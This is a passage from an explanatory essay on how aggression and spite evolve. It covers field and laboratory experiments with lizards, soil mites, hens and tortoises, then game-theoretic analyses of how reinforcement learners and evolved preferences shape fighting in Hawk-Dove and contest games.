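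Harm among consumers can even delay the collapse. Parvinen and Dieckmann also ran their first model with an extra death rate for consumers that rose with the number of other consumers. Selection still drove both populations extinct, but only when harvesting intensity reached about 4.28, about 19 times the level that was fatal without the extra deaths. By killing one another, the consumers kept their numbers low enough for the resource to withstand much heavier harvesting by each of them.

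Fighting among predators may even increase their numbers. Suppose that in each time unit, N prey produce a surplus of N(1 − N/100) prey and each predator must eat 0.5 prey to replace itself. If predators hunt so well that only 20 prey remain, the surplus is 16, enough for 32 predators. If they waste so much time attacking each other that the prey recover to 50, the surplus is 25, enough for 50 predators, or for 42 if the fighting raises each one's needs to 0.6. With still more fighting, prey might rise to 90, but the surplus would fall to 9, enough for only 15 predators at 0.6 prey each.

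This benefit does not explain why predators would evolve to attack each other. The recovered prey feed every predator, including those that never fight, while only attackers lose fitness by attacking. Such spite evolves only under the conditions described earlier, such as a small population or victims that are less related to the attacker than average. Where it evolves, its effect on population size depends on whether the predators had been overexploiting their prey.

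### Too many male lizards

Biologists had generally expected an excess of males to correct itself, because males would fight each other and die or leave. Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005), in *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, tested this with common lizards, whose males bite females while mating. They used twelve netted enclosures, each 10 metres square. Six started with 14 adult males and 4 adult females, and the other six with 4 males and 14 females. Each also received about 43 juveniles and 12 yearlings, evenly divided between the sexes. Lizards could leave through a 20-metre corridor, and the researchers moved those that did to another enclosure in the same group of six.

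The males did not correct their own excess. They died and left at about the same rate in both treatments, but females suffered:

| | Mostly male adults | Mostly female adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Mating scars per female** | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| **Share of female's back injured** | 16% | 6% |
| **Population at the start** | 73 | 73 |
| **Population after a year** | 35 | 118 |

Where males were in excess, adult and yearling females were much more likely to die, and each female produced about two fewer surviving hatchlings. The male share of these populations, across all ages, rose from 56.5% to 81%. The excess reinforced itself, because each female's death increased the number of males per surviving female.

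The difference in population size exaggerates the effect of aggression. The mostly female enclosures began with ten more adult females, which at the usual five eggs each could have laid about 50 more eggs even if males had done no harm. The injuries and deaths are better evidence. Competition with males for food probably does not explain them, because females grew equally well in both treatments and were in equally good condition before winter. The extra deaths came after hibernation, when the lizards mate.

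Le Galliard and colleagues then used a population model to estimate the longer-term effects. Chance variation in the sex ratio made the risk of extinction rise about twice as fast as in a model that ignored males. Adding male aggression made it rise ten times as fast. Letting females move between patches did not remove the danger, partly because they left patches with many females rather than those with many males.

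The experiment shows how aggression can destroy a population, but it does not show evolutionary suicide, because the researchers created the male excess and the males did not evolve during the year. Le Galliard and colleagues call the result an evolutionary trap, in which behaviour that selection favoured under earlier conditions becomes ruinous after a sudden change. A warmer spring that kept more males alive could make their aggression ruinous even if each male stayed as aggressive as before.

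### Armed mites

In *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, Pandey, Porwal and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of male instead of the number. Male soil mites of the species *Sancassania berlesei* come in two forms, fighters and scramblers. Fighters kill rivals with a thickened third pair of legs, which scramblers lack. The researchers set up 16 populations and, from day 58, replaced newly emerged males so that each population had only one form of male.

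Populations with fighters averaged about 52% fewer adults than those with scramblers. The number of females fell immediately after fighters arrived, so males killing each other could not account for the whole difference. On day 82 the researchers heated all the populations to 40°C for 90 hours. Large populations lost about 40% of their adults if they had fighters and less than 1% if they had scramblers. Small populations lost about 42% either way. Those with fighters were also less likely to regain their former size, though the researchers followed them for only 12 days.

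Females from the fighter populations laid about twice as many eggs as the others, probably because fewer mites shared the food. In the models, this kind of relief can halt a decline, but here it was too weak to restore the population, at least in the short time available.

The swaps also bypassed a natural limit on aggression. Hungry juveniles rarely develop into fighters, so the researchers had to bring in well-fed fighters from outside, which were larger than the resident males and may have done unusual damage. As with the lizards, selection did not produce the change. The experiment measures how weapons affect a population once they are common, but not whether they would have become that common without the swaps.

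### Breeding hens by the cage

Hens kept together peck one another, sometimes fatally. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs in shared cages may pick some that lay more because they bully their cagemates. The geneticist William Muir instead housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family according to how the group performed. In 1996 he reported that annual mortality in the shared cages had fallen from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year, largely because hens lived longer.

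Muir also kept an unselected line in single cages, where mortality was 9.1%. Selected hens in shared cages therefore survived about as well as unselected hens in single cages. This comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages by the fourth generation, so better conditions could explain some of the fall in mortality, although a sevenfold drop is hard to attribute to conditions alone.

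The running example, with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, shows why selecting whole cages matters. Suppose a breeder keeps animals in pairs and copies each pair according to its combined payoff. Two Doves earn 4 together, as do a Hawk and a Dove, but two Hawks earn −6. A Hawk gains nothing by taking the prize from its partner, because the breeder also counts the partner's loss. The weight on the rival's payoff in the earlier formula, α, is now −1, and the stable share of Hawks falls from 40% to zero.

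Housing relatives together strengthens this effect. When partners are random, a rare Hawk nearly always lives with a Dove, and their cage scores as well as any other. When they are half-sisters, about a quarter of rare Hawks' partners are also Hawks. Their cages then average 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−6) = 1.5, compared with 4 for cages of Doves, so the breeder soon discards them.

Housing half-sisters together would not stop Hawks from spreading if the breeder still selected individuals. A rare Hawk would average 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−3) = 2.25, compared with 2 for a Dove. The same flock, housed the same way, can therefore evolve to be more or less aggressive depending on whether the breeder selects by individual or group score. The same choice arises in selecting teams of AI agents.

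Muir's hen experiment shows that selection between groups can reduce harm quickly when a breeder arranges for it to outweigh selection within them. Muir accepted or rejected cage-mates together, so they did not compete with each other for places in the next generation. In a wild herd, that competition continues. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that animals evolved restraint for the good of the species, and it leaves open how often selection between groups dominates in nature.

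### Looking for evolutionary suicide in the wild

A population of Hermann's tortoises on Golem Grad, an island in Lake Prespa, may be collapsing because of male aggression. Researchers followed the tortoises for 16 years, according to HuffPost's *Un estudio apunta que las tortugas hembra saltan de los acantilados*. Males far outnumber females in many parts of the island. They ram, bite and mount the females, sometimes wounding them seriously, and some females fall from cliffs while trying to escape. Island females are in worse condition, lay fewer eggs and survive less well than females in a nearby mainland population. If the trend continues, the last female could die by 2083.

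The researchers also tested the females' response to harassment by putting them in pens with an exit that led to a short, safe drop. Mainland females avoided the exit, but island females went over the edge when the researchers added several sexually aroused males. This supports the link between harassment and falls. But nobody knows why the island has so many males. It may have happened by chance, or people may have brought in more males than females, since more than a hundred males have numbers engraved on their shells. Selection for aggression therefore need not have started the decline.

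Extinct populations are even harder to diagnose. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that the fossil record contains an enormous number of extinctions, and that it is difficult to tell whether evolutionary suicide caused them. A species that evolved weapons that took a lot of energy to grow, and then vanished, may have died out because the climate changed. Its weapons may also have resulted from plentiful food rather than causing its decline.

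Many populations may also avoid collapse. Parvinen and Dieckmann list several mechanisms that can prevent it, including extra disadvantages to carrying the harmful trait and high relatedness among neighbours. Females may evolve resistance to harassment as males evolve to harass them more. Animals may also leave the places where aggression is worst, although the lizards did not.

The clearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which researchers can watch a trait spread and count the survivors. In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported that some cheating strains of a social bacterium increased within mixed populations and then drove them extinct. To establish the same for the tortoises, biologists would have to show that the more aggressive males left more offspring, that the offspring inherited the aggression, and that its spread, rather than the surplus of males alone,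 was causing the decline.

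## Where reinforcement learning departs from selection, from 1997

Animals and programs can become more or less aggressive without births or deaths by changing their behaviour in response to rewards. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed that a simple kind of reinforcement learning follows the replicator equation if each adjustment is very small. Most learning programs differ from their model in at least one way, and some of these differences change how much the programs fight.

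### From rewards to the replicator equation

Börgers and Sarin started from a learning model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s. In a simple version, a learner plays Hawk with probability p and Dove otherwise. After each move it receives a reward r between 0 and 1 and becomes more likely to repeat that move. If θ is the step size, p rises by θr(1 − p) after a Hawk move and falls by θrp after a Dove move.

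In the running example, with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the worst result is −10 and the best is 4. On the new scale these become 0 and 1, and the payoff of 0 for retreating becomes 0.71. Suppose θ is 0.1 and p, the learner's probability of playing Hawk, is 10%. If it attacks and wins, p rises to 19%. If it retreats from a Hawk, p falls to 9.3%. Retreating with nothing still makes the learner more likely to retreat again, but the change is smaller than the one a win produces in favor of attacking.

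Let r_H and r_D be the average rewards for the two moves. The learner plays Hawk with probability p and Dove with probability 1 − p, so the average change in p is

p · θr_H(1 − p) − (1 − p) · θr_D p = θp(1 − p)(r_H − r_D).

Apart from the constant θ, this is the replicator equation for two strategies, with reward in place of fitness. When θ is tiny, the learner plays many contests before p changes noticeably, so good and bad luck average out.

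When the step size θ is large, luck can decide what the learner ends up doing. A learner that starts at p = 50% and meets only Doves should learn to attack, since Hawk earns 4 and Dove earns 2. But each time it plays Dove and shares the prize, it also becomes more likely to play Dove again. The learner has a 24% chance of never attacking when θ = 0.5, but practically none when θ = 0.01.

### One shared policy or two learners

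A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses its actions. In self-play, one policy controls both contestants, so any change in its behaviour also changes its opponent's. Its probability of playing Hawk then obeys

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 5p),

where 2 − 5p is the advantage of Hawk over Dove, (V − pC)/2, in the running example. The policy settles at 40% Hawk, as a large population does.

Two separate learners that keep meeting each other behave differently. If one plays Hawk with probability x and the other with probability y, then

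dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5y),

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 5x).

Neither learner changes if both attack exactly 40% of the time. But suppose that x is 41% and y is 39%. Attacking now gives the first learner a slightly higher payoff than retreating, because its opponent attacks less than 40% of the time, and retreating is slightly better for the second. The first therefore becomes more aggressive and the second less so, which widens the gap. While the gap is small, it doubles every 0.58 units of time. Eventually one learner always attacks and the other always retreats, so they stop fighting. Their average payoff is then 2, compared with 1.2 when both attack 40% of the time, but one gets 4 every time and the other gets nothing.

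A single function accounts for both outcomes:

Φ = 2x + 2y − 5xy.

When one learner changes its behaviour, Φ changes by the same amount as that learner's expected payoff. Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game. Under a shared policy, x = y and Φ = 4x − 5x², which reaches its maximum of 0.8 at 40% Hawk. Separate learners can keep increasing Φ until one is a Hawk and the other a Dove, where Φ is 2. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) gives conditions under which separate learners settle down in a broader class of potential games, in which the players' situation can change from move to move. Most games have no function like Φ, and *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) stresses that evolution therefore need not improve anything.

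The division into Hawk and Dove resembles the Bourgeois rule, except that the learners' histories, rather than ownership, determine who attacks. But it ends the fighting only if the same two learners keep meeting or can recognise each other. If ten separate learners meet in random pairs, the only stable outcome is that four always attack and six never do. Two Hawks then meet in 13% of contests, close to the 16% in a large population. The learners also take longer to divide into these roles, because small differences between them grow only a ninth as fast as between two learners.

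### Exploration

A learner that always takes the action that has worked best may never find out that another has become better. Many programs therefore try inferior actions some of the time. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the program keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. One way to add exploration is to set the odds of playing Hawk rather than Dove at

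e^((Q_H − Q_D)/T),

where Q_H and Q_D are the estimates and T is the temperature. If the estimate for Hawk is higher by 1, the program plays Hawk 73% of the time at T = 1 and 55% of the time at T = 5.

Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, described this kind of learning as a combination of selection and mutation. For a shared policy in the Hawk-Dove game, the equation is

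dp/dt = p(1 − p)[(V − pC)/2 − T ln(p/(1 − p))].

The first term in the square brackets comes from the replicator equation. The second pulls the policy towards using both actions equally often. The full equation assumes that the program updates both estimates equally often, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) note in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that dividing each update by how often the program takes that action removes this discrepancy.

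The policy settles where the two terms cancel:

T ln(p/(1 − p)) = (V − pC)/2.

At p = V/C the right-hand side is zero. If V/C is below one half, the left-hand side is negative there, so p has to rise to restore the balance. If V/C is above one half, p has to fall. Exploration therefore makes the learners more aggressive when the prize is worth less than half the cost of injury, and less aggressive when it is worth more. With an injury cost of 10, the Hawk share changes as follows:

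| Temperature (T) | Hawk moves with a prize of 4 | Hawk moves with a prize of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 44% | 66% |
| 5 | 48% | 56% |
| Very high | 50% | 50% |

With a prize of 4, the share of contests that end in injury rises from 16% to 20% at T = 1 and 23% at T = 5, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 1.01 and then 0.85. With a prize of 12, selection would eliminate Doves, but a learner with T = 1 still plays Dove 15% of the time because it explores.

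Too much exploration stops two separate learners from taking up different roles. Kianercy and Galstyan showed that games such as Hawk-Dove have a critical level of exploration above which only one resting point remains. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, this level is about T = 1.24. At T = 1, one learner plays Hawk 80% of the time and the other 12%, so they fight in 9% of their contests. Just above T = 1.24, both play Hawk 45% of the time and fight in 20% of their contests.

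### Large steps

The replicator equation describes continuous change, but animals breed in generations and programs learn in steps. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three processes that approach the replicator equation when their steps are small. It studies them in two-action games where each action has the higher payoff when the other is common, as in Hawk-Dove.

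In their biological model, the population always reaches the stable mixture, however long a generation lasts. Successful types leave more offspring in a longer generation, but the total population also grows, and dividing by this total keeps each type's share from overshooting.

Learning by exponential weights, a standard algorithm, has no such safeguard. After each round, it multiplies the odds of playing Hawk by

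e^(h(V − pC)/2),

where h is the step size. In the running example, a shared policy settles at 40% Hawk as long as h is no more than 5/3. At h = 2 it overshoots, and ends up alternating between 69% Hawk and 11% Hawk.

The learners still attack 40% of the time on average, but injuries become more common. Two Hawks meet in 48% of contests in the aggressive rounds and 1% in the peaceful ones, an average of 25% instead of 16%. The increase results from learners attacking at the same time, so a record of only how often they attack would not show it.

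Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved that learning becomes chaotic with still larger steps, unless V/C is exactly one half. Two learners that start almost alike can then keep drifting apart and coming close again without end. The third process, in which individuals copy others that are doing better, can also fail to settle if its steps are large and V/C is between one third and two thirds. Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, had already found chaos with only two strategies in one discrete version of the replicator equation. Whether learners fight more than animals would can therefore depend on the step size, which is unrelated to the prize or the injury.

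### Softmax policy gradients

Neural networks usually produce a number for each action, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Policy-gradient training adjusts the logits to raise the expected reward. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the adjustment for symmetric games. The logit for action i changes in proportion to

pᵢ(Qᵢ − v),

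where pᵢ is the action's probability, Qᵢ its expected reward and v the policy's average reward.

This looks like the replicator equation, but it describes the logit rather than the probability. Converting the change in the logits into a change in the probability of playing Hawk introduces a second factor of p(1 − p), so that

dp/dt = k[p(1 − p)]²(V − pC)/2,

where k is a constant that depends on the step size. A shared policy still settles at 40% Hawk. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites a proof that an evolutionarily stable strategy is also stable under softmax policy gradients in symmetric games, and later work showing that in self-play a form of this stability survives the randomness that exploration introduces.

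The extra factor makes learning very slow once a policy has almost stopped using one of its actions. Suppose a learner has met only Doves and now attacks 999 times in 1,000. Its opponents then all become Hawks, so each attack loses it 3 on average. Its Hawk probability takes 2.3 units of time to fall to 50% under the replicator equation, but 84 under a softmax policy gradient, even with k set so that both processes move equally fast at 50%.

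Hennes (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed that ordinary softmax policy gradients can perform badly after even mild changes in conditions. A one-line change to the training method restores the replicator equation by adjusting the logits directly by the differences in reward. The modified method adapted much faster in two simplified forms of poker and in the card game Goofspiel. These tests did not involve fighting, but the ordinary method's slow adaptation comes from the softmax formula, so it should affect any learner that has almost abandoned an action.

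### Remembering earlier contests

None of the learners so far remembers what its opponent did in the last contest. A learner with memory can retaliate from one contest to the next, which the animals in the 1973 simulation could do only within a contest. Suppose two learners play Dove until one attacks, and the other then plays Hawk in every later contest. The attacker gets 4 once and at best 0 in each contest after that, whereas restraint brings 2 each time. If each contest counts γ times as much as the one before it, restraint is worth 2/(1 − γ) in total, which is more than the attacker's 4 if γ is above one half.

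This calculation shows that memory can make peace stable, but not that learners will reach it. The best evidence that they can comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two Q-learners came to cooperate if they changed their estimates slowly and gave future rewards enough weight. They repeated moves that had gone well and switched after moves that had not. Learners that changed their estimates slowly but gave future rewards little weight still cooperated at a moderate level.

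Fighting in Hawk-Dove is worse for both sides than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a learner that faces an aggressive opponent does better to give way. The minority game is closer to Hawk-Dove. An odd number of players choose between two options and those who choose the less popular one win, so here too it pays to do what the others are not doing. Zheng and colleagues report that learners that remembered only their own actions kept producing large swings. Q-learners that knew how many players had chosen each option in the last round could coordinate almost perfectly, given moderate exploration and enough weight on past and future rewards. Most settled on a fixed choice, while one kept switching, which helped all the others but not itself.

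Separate learners do not always settle into fixed roles. In another minority-game study, each learner used a modified policy-gradient method to adjust its action probabilities directly. The learners continued to choose almost at random, but their choices tended to offset one another slightly, which kept the swings small.

It is still uncertain which of these learning rules describe people. According to Zheng and colleagues, imitation can explain about 62% of the strategic choices people make in experiments, and more recent experiments suggest that people respond to what others do rather than to what they earn. The review argues that reinforcement learning can explain much of the rest, but notes that few experiments have tested its basic principles directly and that other models of learning may fit the same behaviour. It treats the two kinds of learning as complementary.

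Zheng and colleagues report that in simulated ecosystems, learning by predators tends to stabilise the numbers of both species, while learning by prey often makes the numbers oscillate and sometimes leads to collapse.

### Learning in contests of endurance and spending

Whether animals share a policy or learn separately also affects the war of attrition. With a prize of 10, each animal at the ESS leaves at a rate of 1/10. Suppose two separate learners begin there and one happens to become slightly more persistent, leaving at a rate of 0.09. For each further unit of time it stays, the rival now gains 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 on average but loses 1, so it learns to leave earlier. The first learner then gains by staying longer and becomes more persistent still. Eventually the rival leaves at once and the first learner takes the prize without waiting. A shared policy would instead return to the mixture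 of persistence times found in a large population.

The peace between separate learners may not last. As among animals that always let the first arrival win, the winner's readiness to wait can drift downwards until the rival gains by staying. Occasional exploration by the rival prevents this, because a winner that gives up too soon then does worse.

In all-pay contests, the higher spender wins and both lose what they spent, so strategies keep changing endlessly. If one rival for a prize of 100 usually spends 40, the other does best to spend 41, and the first then does best to spend 42. Once both spend nearly 100, it is better to give up, and the remaining rival can then win by spending very little.

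Adding the opponent's spending to each learner's payoff in such a contest, then subtracting 50, makes the two payoffs always add up to zero. The differences between the payoffs of a learner's own choices stay the same, so replicator-like learning is unaffected. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues explain that in a two-player zero-sum game, play under the replicator equation keeps circling an equilibrium in which the players use all their strategies, without getting any closer to it. In discrete steps, play moves further away. Hennes notes that the long-run averages do approach the equilibrium, so each learner would spend an average of 50 even though neither learner's spending ever settled down.

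Separate learners can settle if the chance of winning rises smoothly with effort. In Tullock's contest with two rivals, a prize of 100 and m = 1, the rate at which extra effort raises a learner's own expected payoff is

100y/(x + y)² − 1,

where x is its own effort and y its opponent's. If both start near 25 and follow this gradient, they return to 25, the Nash equilibrium. Selection in a population of two would take them to 50, because it also rewards the rival's loss. These are predictions for idealised learners that take very small steps, and exploration or large steps could change them.

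### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy is a training method that borrows mutation from biology but, despite its name, usually improves a single policy. In each round it does the following:

1. It makes many copies of the policy and adds small random changes to their parameters.
2. It scores each copy.
3. It moves the original policy in the direction of the changes that scored well, and discards the copies.

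If eᵢ is the random change to copy i and Fᵢ is its score, the policy moves in proportion to

F₁e₁ + F₂e₂ + … + Fₙeₙ.

On average, this follows the gradient of the policy's own expected score. If the copies play separate matches against outside opponents, harming an opponent helps only if it raises the copy's own score. The copies have no descendants, so an opponent's loss can't make room for them.

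The same is true even when the copies play one another. If one copy's random change makes it more aggressive and lowers the others' scores, the others' own random changes have less influence. Those changes are unrelated to the first copy's, so the effect averages out, and the policy in the running example settles at 40% Hawk.

Subtracting the group's average score from each copy's score, a common way to reduce the effect of luck, can undo this. If the copies have played one another, an aggressive copy gains credit by lowering the average. In the earlier example of four animals, a mutant that always attacked kept its payoff at 1.2 but lowered the others' to 0.4. If the four are copies of a policy, their average score is 0.6, so the aggressive copy gets credit for scoring 0.6 above average.

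The rival's payoff then has a weight of α = 1/(n − 1), as it does when n animals compete to reproduce. With four copies, the policy settles at playing Hawk 80% of the time instead of 40%. Ranking the copies by score has a similar effect. Programmers can avoid these effects by testing each copy against separate opponents, or by subtracting an average that the copy's behaviour cannot influence.

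## Selection on preferences for harming rivals, from 2000

In the evolutionary models so far, an animal or program inherits a rule for how to fight. Selection can also act on inherited preferences, with each agent choosing whatever serves its preferences best in a contest, given what the opponent will do. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari named this the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. Reproductive success depends only on the material payoff, which is the prize won minus the losses suffered, so an agent that enjoys harming rivals gets no extra offspring for the enjoyment.

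A preference for harming rivals can benefit an agent, even though it leads the agent to give up some of its own payoff, because opponents that can see the preference may give way. Suppose an agent in the running example, with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, subtracts α times its opponent's payoff from its own. Here α describes what the agent wants, whereas earlier it described what selection rewards. Against a Hawk, attacking is worth −3 + 3α to this agent and retreating is worth −4α. If α is above 3/7 (about 0.43), the agent therefore prefers to attack whatever its opponent does. A selfish opponent that knows this does best to retreat, so the spiteful agent gets the whole 4 without a fight, compared with an average of 1.2 each for two selfish agents that attack 40% of the time.

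Two spiteful agents always fight and get an average payoff of −3. If the population contains only these two types, spite spreads to 48% of agents. Injuries then occur in 28% of contests instead of 16%, and the average payoff across the population falls from 1.2 to 0.62.

### A rival that wants to win by more

Leininger (2008) analyzed Tullock's contest in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, published the following year in Public Choice. Two players compete for a prize of 100, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. Player 1 is selfish. Player 2 cares about its own payoff minus its rival's, so its α is 1.

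If the players spend x₁ and x₂, player 1 stops adding to its spending when another unit gains it exactly one unit of prize:

100x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

Extra spending by player 2 raises its own expected prize and lowers player 1's by the same amount. Player 2 counts both, so it stops when

200x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

Both conditions hold only if x₂ = 2x₁, which gives x₁ = 22.2 and x₂ = 44.4. The table compares this pair with pairs of the same type.

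| | Spending | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Two selfish players** | 25 each | 25 each |
| **Relative player against selfish player** | 44.4 and 22.2 | 22.2 and 11.1 |
| **Two relative players** | 50 each | 0 each |

The relative player earns 22.2, twice as much as its selfish opponent but less than the 25 that two selfish players each earn. In a very large population, nearly all selfish players meet one another and earn 25, so the relative player's preference dies out. In a population of five or fewer, a single relative player lowers the others' average below its own payoff, and the preference can spread.

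Leininger proved that selfishness is the only stable preference in an infinite population, if the weight α can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In a population of N players, the stable weight is α = 1/(N − 1), the same weight that selection gave to a rival's losses in Schaffer's test. Players then spend exactly as much as when selection acts on spending directly, so in these contests a taste for harm adds no aggression beyond what a small population already produces.

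A taste for harming rivals fails in a large population because the rival hardly reduces its spending in response. A selfish player's best reply to an opponent who spends x is to spend 10√x − x, which is highest when x is 25. Raising x slightly above 25 barely changes the reply, and raising it to 44.4 lowers the reply only from 25 to 22.2.

Against a spiteful player, mild altruism does better than selfishness. An altruist that adds a third of its rival's payoff to its own spends 12.5 against a relative player, which then spends 37.5 instead of the 44.4 it would spend against a selfish player. The altruist's payoff is 12.5, compared with 11.1 for a selfish player. Konrad (2002), in *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, found that a mixture of altruists and envious players can be evolutionarily stable if those are the only two types, and that the mixture does better than a population of narrowly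 rational players.

A concern for relative payoff can also start fights that selfish players would avoid. Suppose one player can either accept 30 of the 100 and leave the rest to its rival, or refuse and fight a contest. If both players are selfish, each would keep 25 by fighting, so the player accepts. If both care about relative payoff, accepting leaves the player 40 behind, whereas fighting leaves both with zero, so the player gives up the 30 and fights. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, analysed this kind of choice for small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries. Their earlier paper, *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (2011), found that selection can favour altruism towards one's own group combined with spite towards the other group.

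### Whether rivals back down

Work on preferences of this form began with altruism. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, showed that the outcome depends on how one player's effort affects the value of the other's. In 2000 Bolle, in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and Alex Possajennikov, in a separate paper, extended the model to spite. A player that puts in effort x against a rival's effort y earns

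(m + ky)x − x².

If k is negative, more effort by one player makes the other's effort less productive, so a selfish rival responds by reducing its own effort. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes. If k is positive, the efforts are strategic complements, and a selfish rival responds by increasing its effort.

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes two people fishing in the same lake, with m = 10 and k = −1/2. Two selfish fishers each put in 4 and earn 16. A spiteful fisher with α = 1/2 puts in 4.52, and its selfish rival cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher earns 16.02 and the rival 14.98. Spite can therefore spread even in an infinite population, because 16.02 is more than the 16 a selfish fisher earns against another selfish fisher.

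It can't take over completely, however. Two fishers with α = 1/2 earn 14.81 each, which is less than the 14.98 a selfish fisher earns against one of them. To find the stable weight, suppose every resident has the same α. A resident's best reply to an effort of x is

[m + (1 − α)kx]/2.

If a mutant raises its effort by one small unit above the residents', the resident's reply changes by (1 − α)k/2 units, which adds (1 − α)k²x/2 to the mutant's payoff. The mutant's extra effort also changes its payoff directly, by αkx, a loss when k is negative and α positive. The two effects cancel when

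α = −k/(2 − k).

In the lake, the stable α is 0.2, and every fisher puts in 4.17 and earns 15.6 instead of 16. If k is 1/2, the stable α is −1/3, which means altruism, and both players earn 46.9, compared with 44.4 if they were selfish. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), when a group's behaviour is at a stable equilibrium, greater altruism throughout the group never lowers its total payoff, so greater spite never raises it.

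In the lake example, a spiteful fisher cuts its effort less than a selfish one does when its rival fishes more. A selfish fisher responds to a rival's effort of y with an effort of 5 − 0.25y, and one with α = 0.2 responds with 5 − 0.2y. An animal could inherit such a response without having any preferences about its rival's success. Alger points out that biologists' models of negotiation, in which two animals repeatedly adjust to each other's last effort, can lead to the same equations.

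Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003; journal version 2007) extended the argument beyond spite and altruism in *What to Maximize if You Must*. They added a distortion, such as overconfidence or a concern for status, to each player's true payoff. They proved that in almost every game with continuous choices, some degree of almost any distortion raises a player's true payoff if the opponent can see it. Selection then never leads to a population in which every player simply maximises their true payoff.

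In the lake example, a fisher that puts in an effort of 4.1 instead of 4 loses only 0.01 if its rival does not react, because payoffs are nearly flat around the best choice. But the rival does react, cutting its effort by 0.025, which adds 0.05 to the fisher's payoff. Halving the deviation would quarter the loss but only halve the gain, so a small enough distortion in the right direction always raises the fisher's payoff.

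Whether spite helps a player depends on the game. It helps in the lake example because the rival backs down, but it hurts where efforts are complements, because a spiteful player works less and its partner then does too. Tullock's contest between equals is one of the rare exceptions to the theorem, since a very small change in one player's effort does not change the rival's. The theorem shows only that selfishness does not take over, not that populations become more aggressive.

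### When opponents cannot see the taste

A taste can influence an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. In the lake example, a selfish fisher that cannot tell what kind of opponent it has met always puts in 4. A spiteful fisher with α = 1/2 then puts in 4.5 and earns 15.75, less than the 16 that selfish fishers earn from each other. In the Hawk-Dove example, a rare agent with a hidden taste for harm always attacks and averages 1.2, the same as everyone else.

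*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) showed that when nobody can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Alger's review likewise concludes that with random pairing and hidden preferences, selection favours agents that maximise their own fitness. This is the most serious objection to explaining aggression as commitment, because agents have good reason to mislead each other. A selfish agent that could pass for a spiteful one would get a payoff of 4 against other selfish agents and could still run from truly spiteful ones. Once such bluffing was common, agents would gain by calling the bluff, as Maynard Smith and Price had argued about faked rage.

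Partial information can preserve some of the advantage. Heifetz and colleagues analysed an example in which players see each other's preferences only some of the time, see them with errors, or signal them at a cost. In all three versions, distorted preferences survived for almost all settings of the model. But a very poor signal may preserve little of the advantage. *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that if signals reveal almost nothing, all strict Nash equilibria are evolutionarily stable, however often players receive the signals. In a strict Nash equilibrium, any player that changed its behaviour alone would do worse.

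Being recognised can also be a disadvantage if agents choose their partners. In the Hawk-Dove example, a selfish agent averages 1.2 against another selfish agent and gets 0 against a spiteful one. If selfish agents could refuse spiteful partners and pair with each other, spiteful agents would be left to fight each other and would get −3. Selfish agents would not necessarily win either. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that they can become trapped in outcomes that are bad for both partners.

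### Agents that ignore what their rivals want

Spite can be unstable even when players observe each other's preferences perfectly. Dekel and colleagues found that if selection can produce any preference and everyone can see it, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that neither player could gain without the other losing. The argument relies on what theorists call the secret handshake. A mutant in the lake that is indifferent between all outcomes would be willing to put in 4.17 against the spiteful residents, earning 15.6 as they do, and only 3.33 against its own kind, earning 16.7, so such mutants would spread.

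DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, objected that earlier models assumed every agent adjusts to what its opponent wants. Spite benefits an agent in the lake example because a selfish rival adjusts to it by backing off. A rival that committed itself to a fixed effort would not back off.

They therefore let two kinds of agent compete in a broad class of games that includes the fishing game. Rational agents put a weight on the opponent's payoff and play their best reply to the opponent they meet. Fixed agents always take the same action. Each agent can see the other's weight or fixed action in advance. With both kinds present, no strategy is an ESS. In the fishing game, agents that always put in 4.17 do as well as the spiteful residents, so they can spread by chance. Selfish rational agents can likewise spread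 in a population that always puts in 4, because they do as well as the residents.

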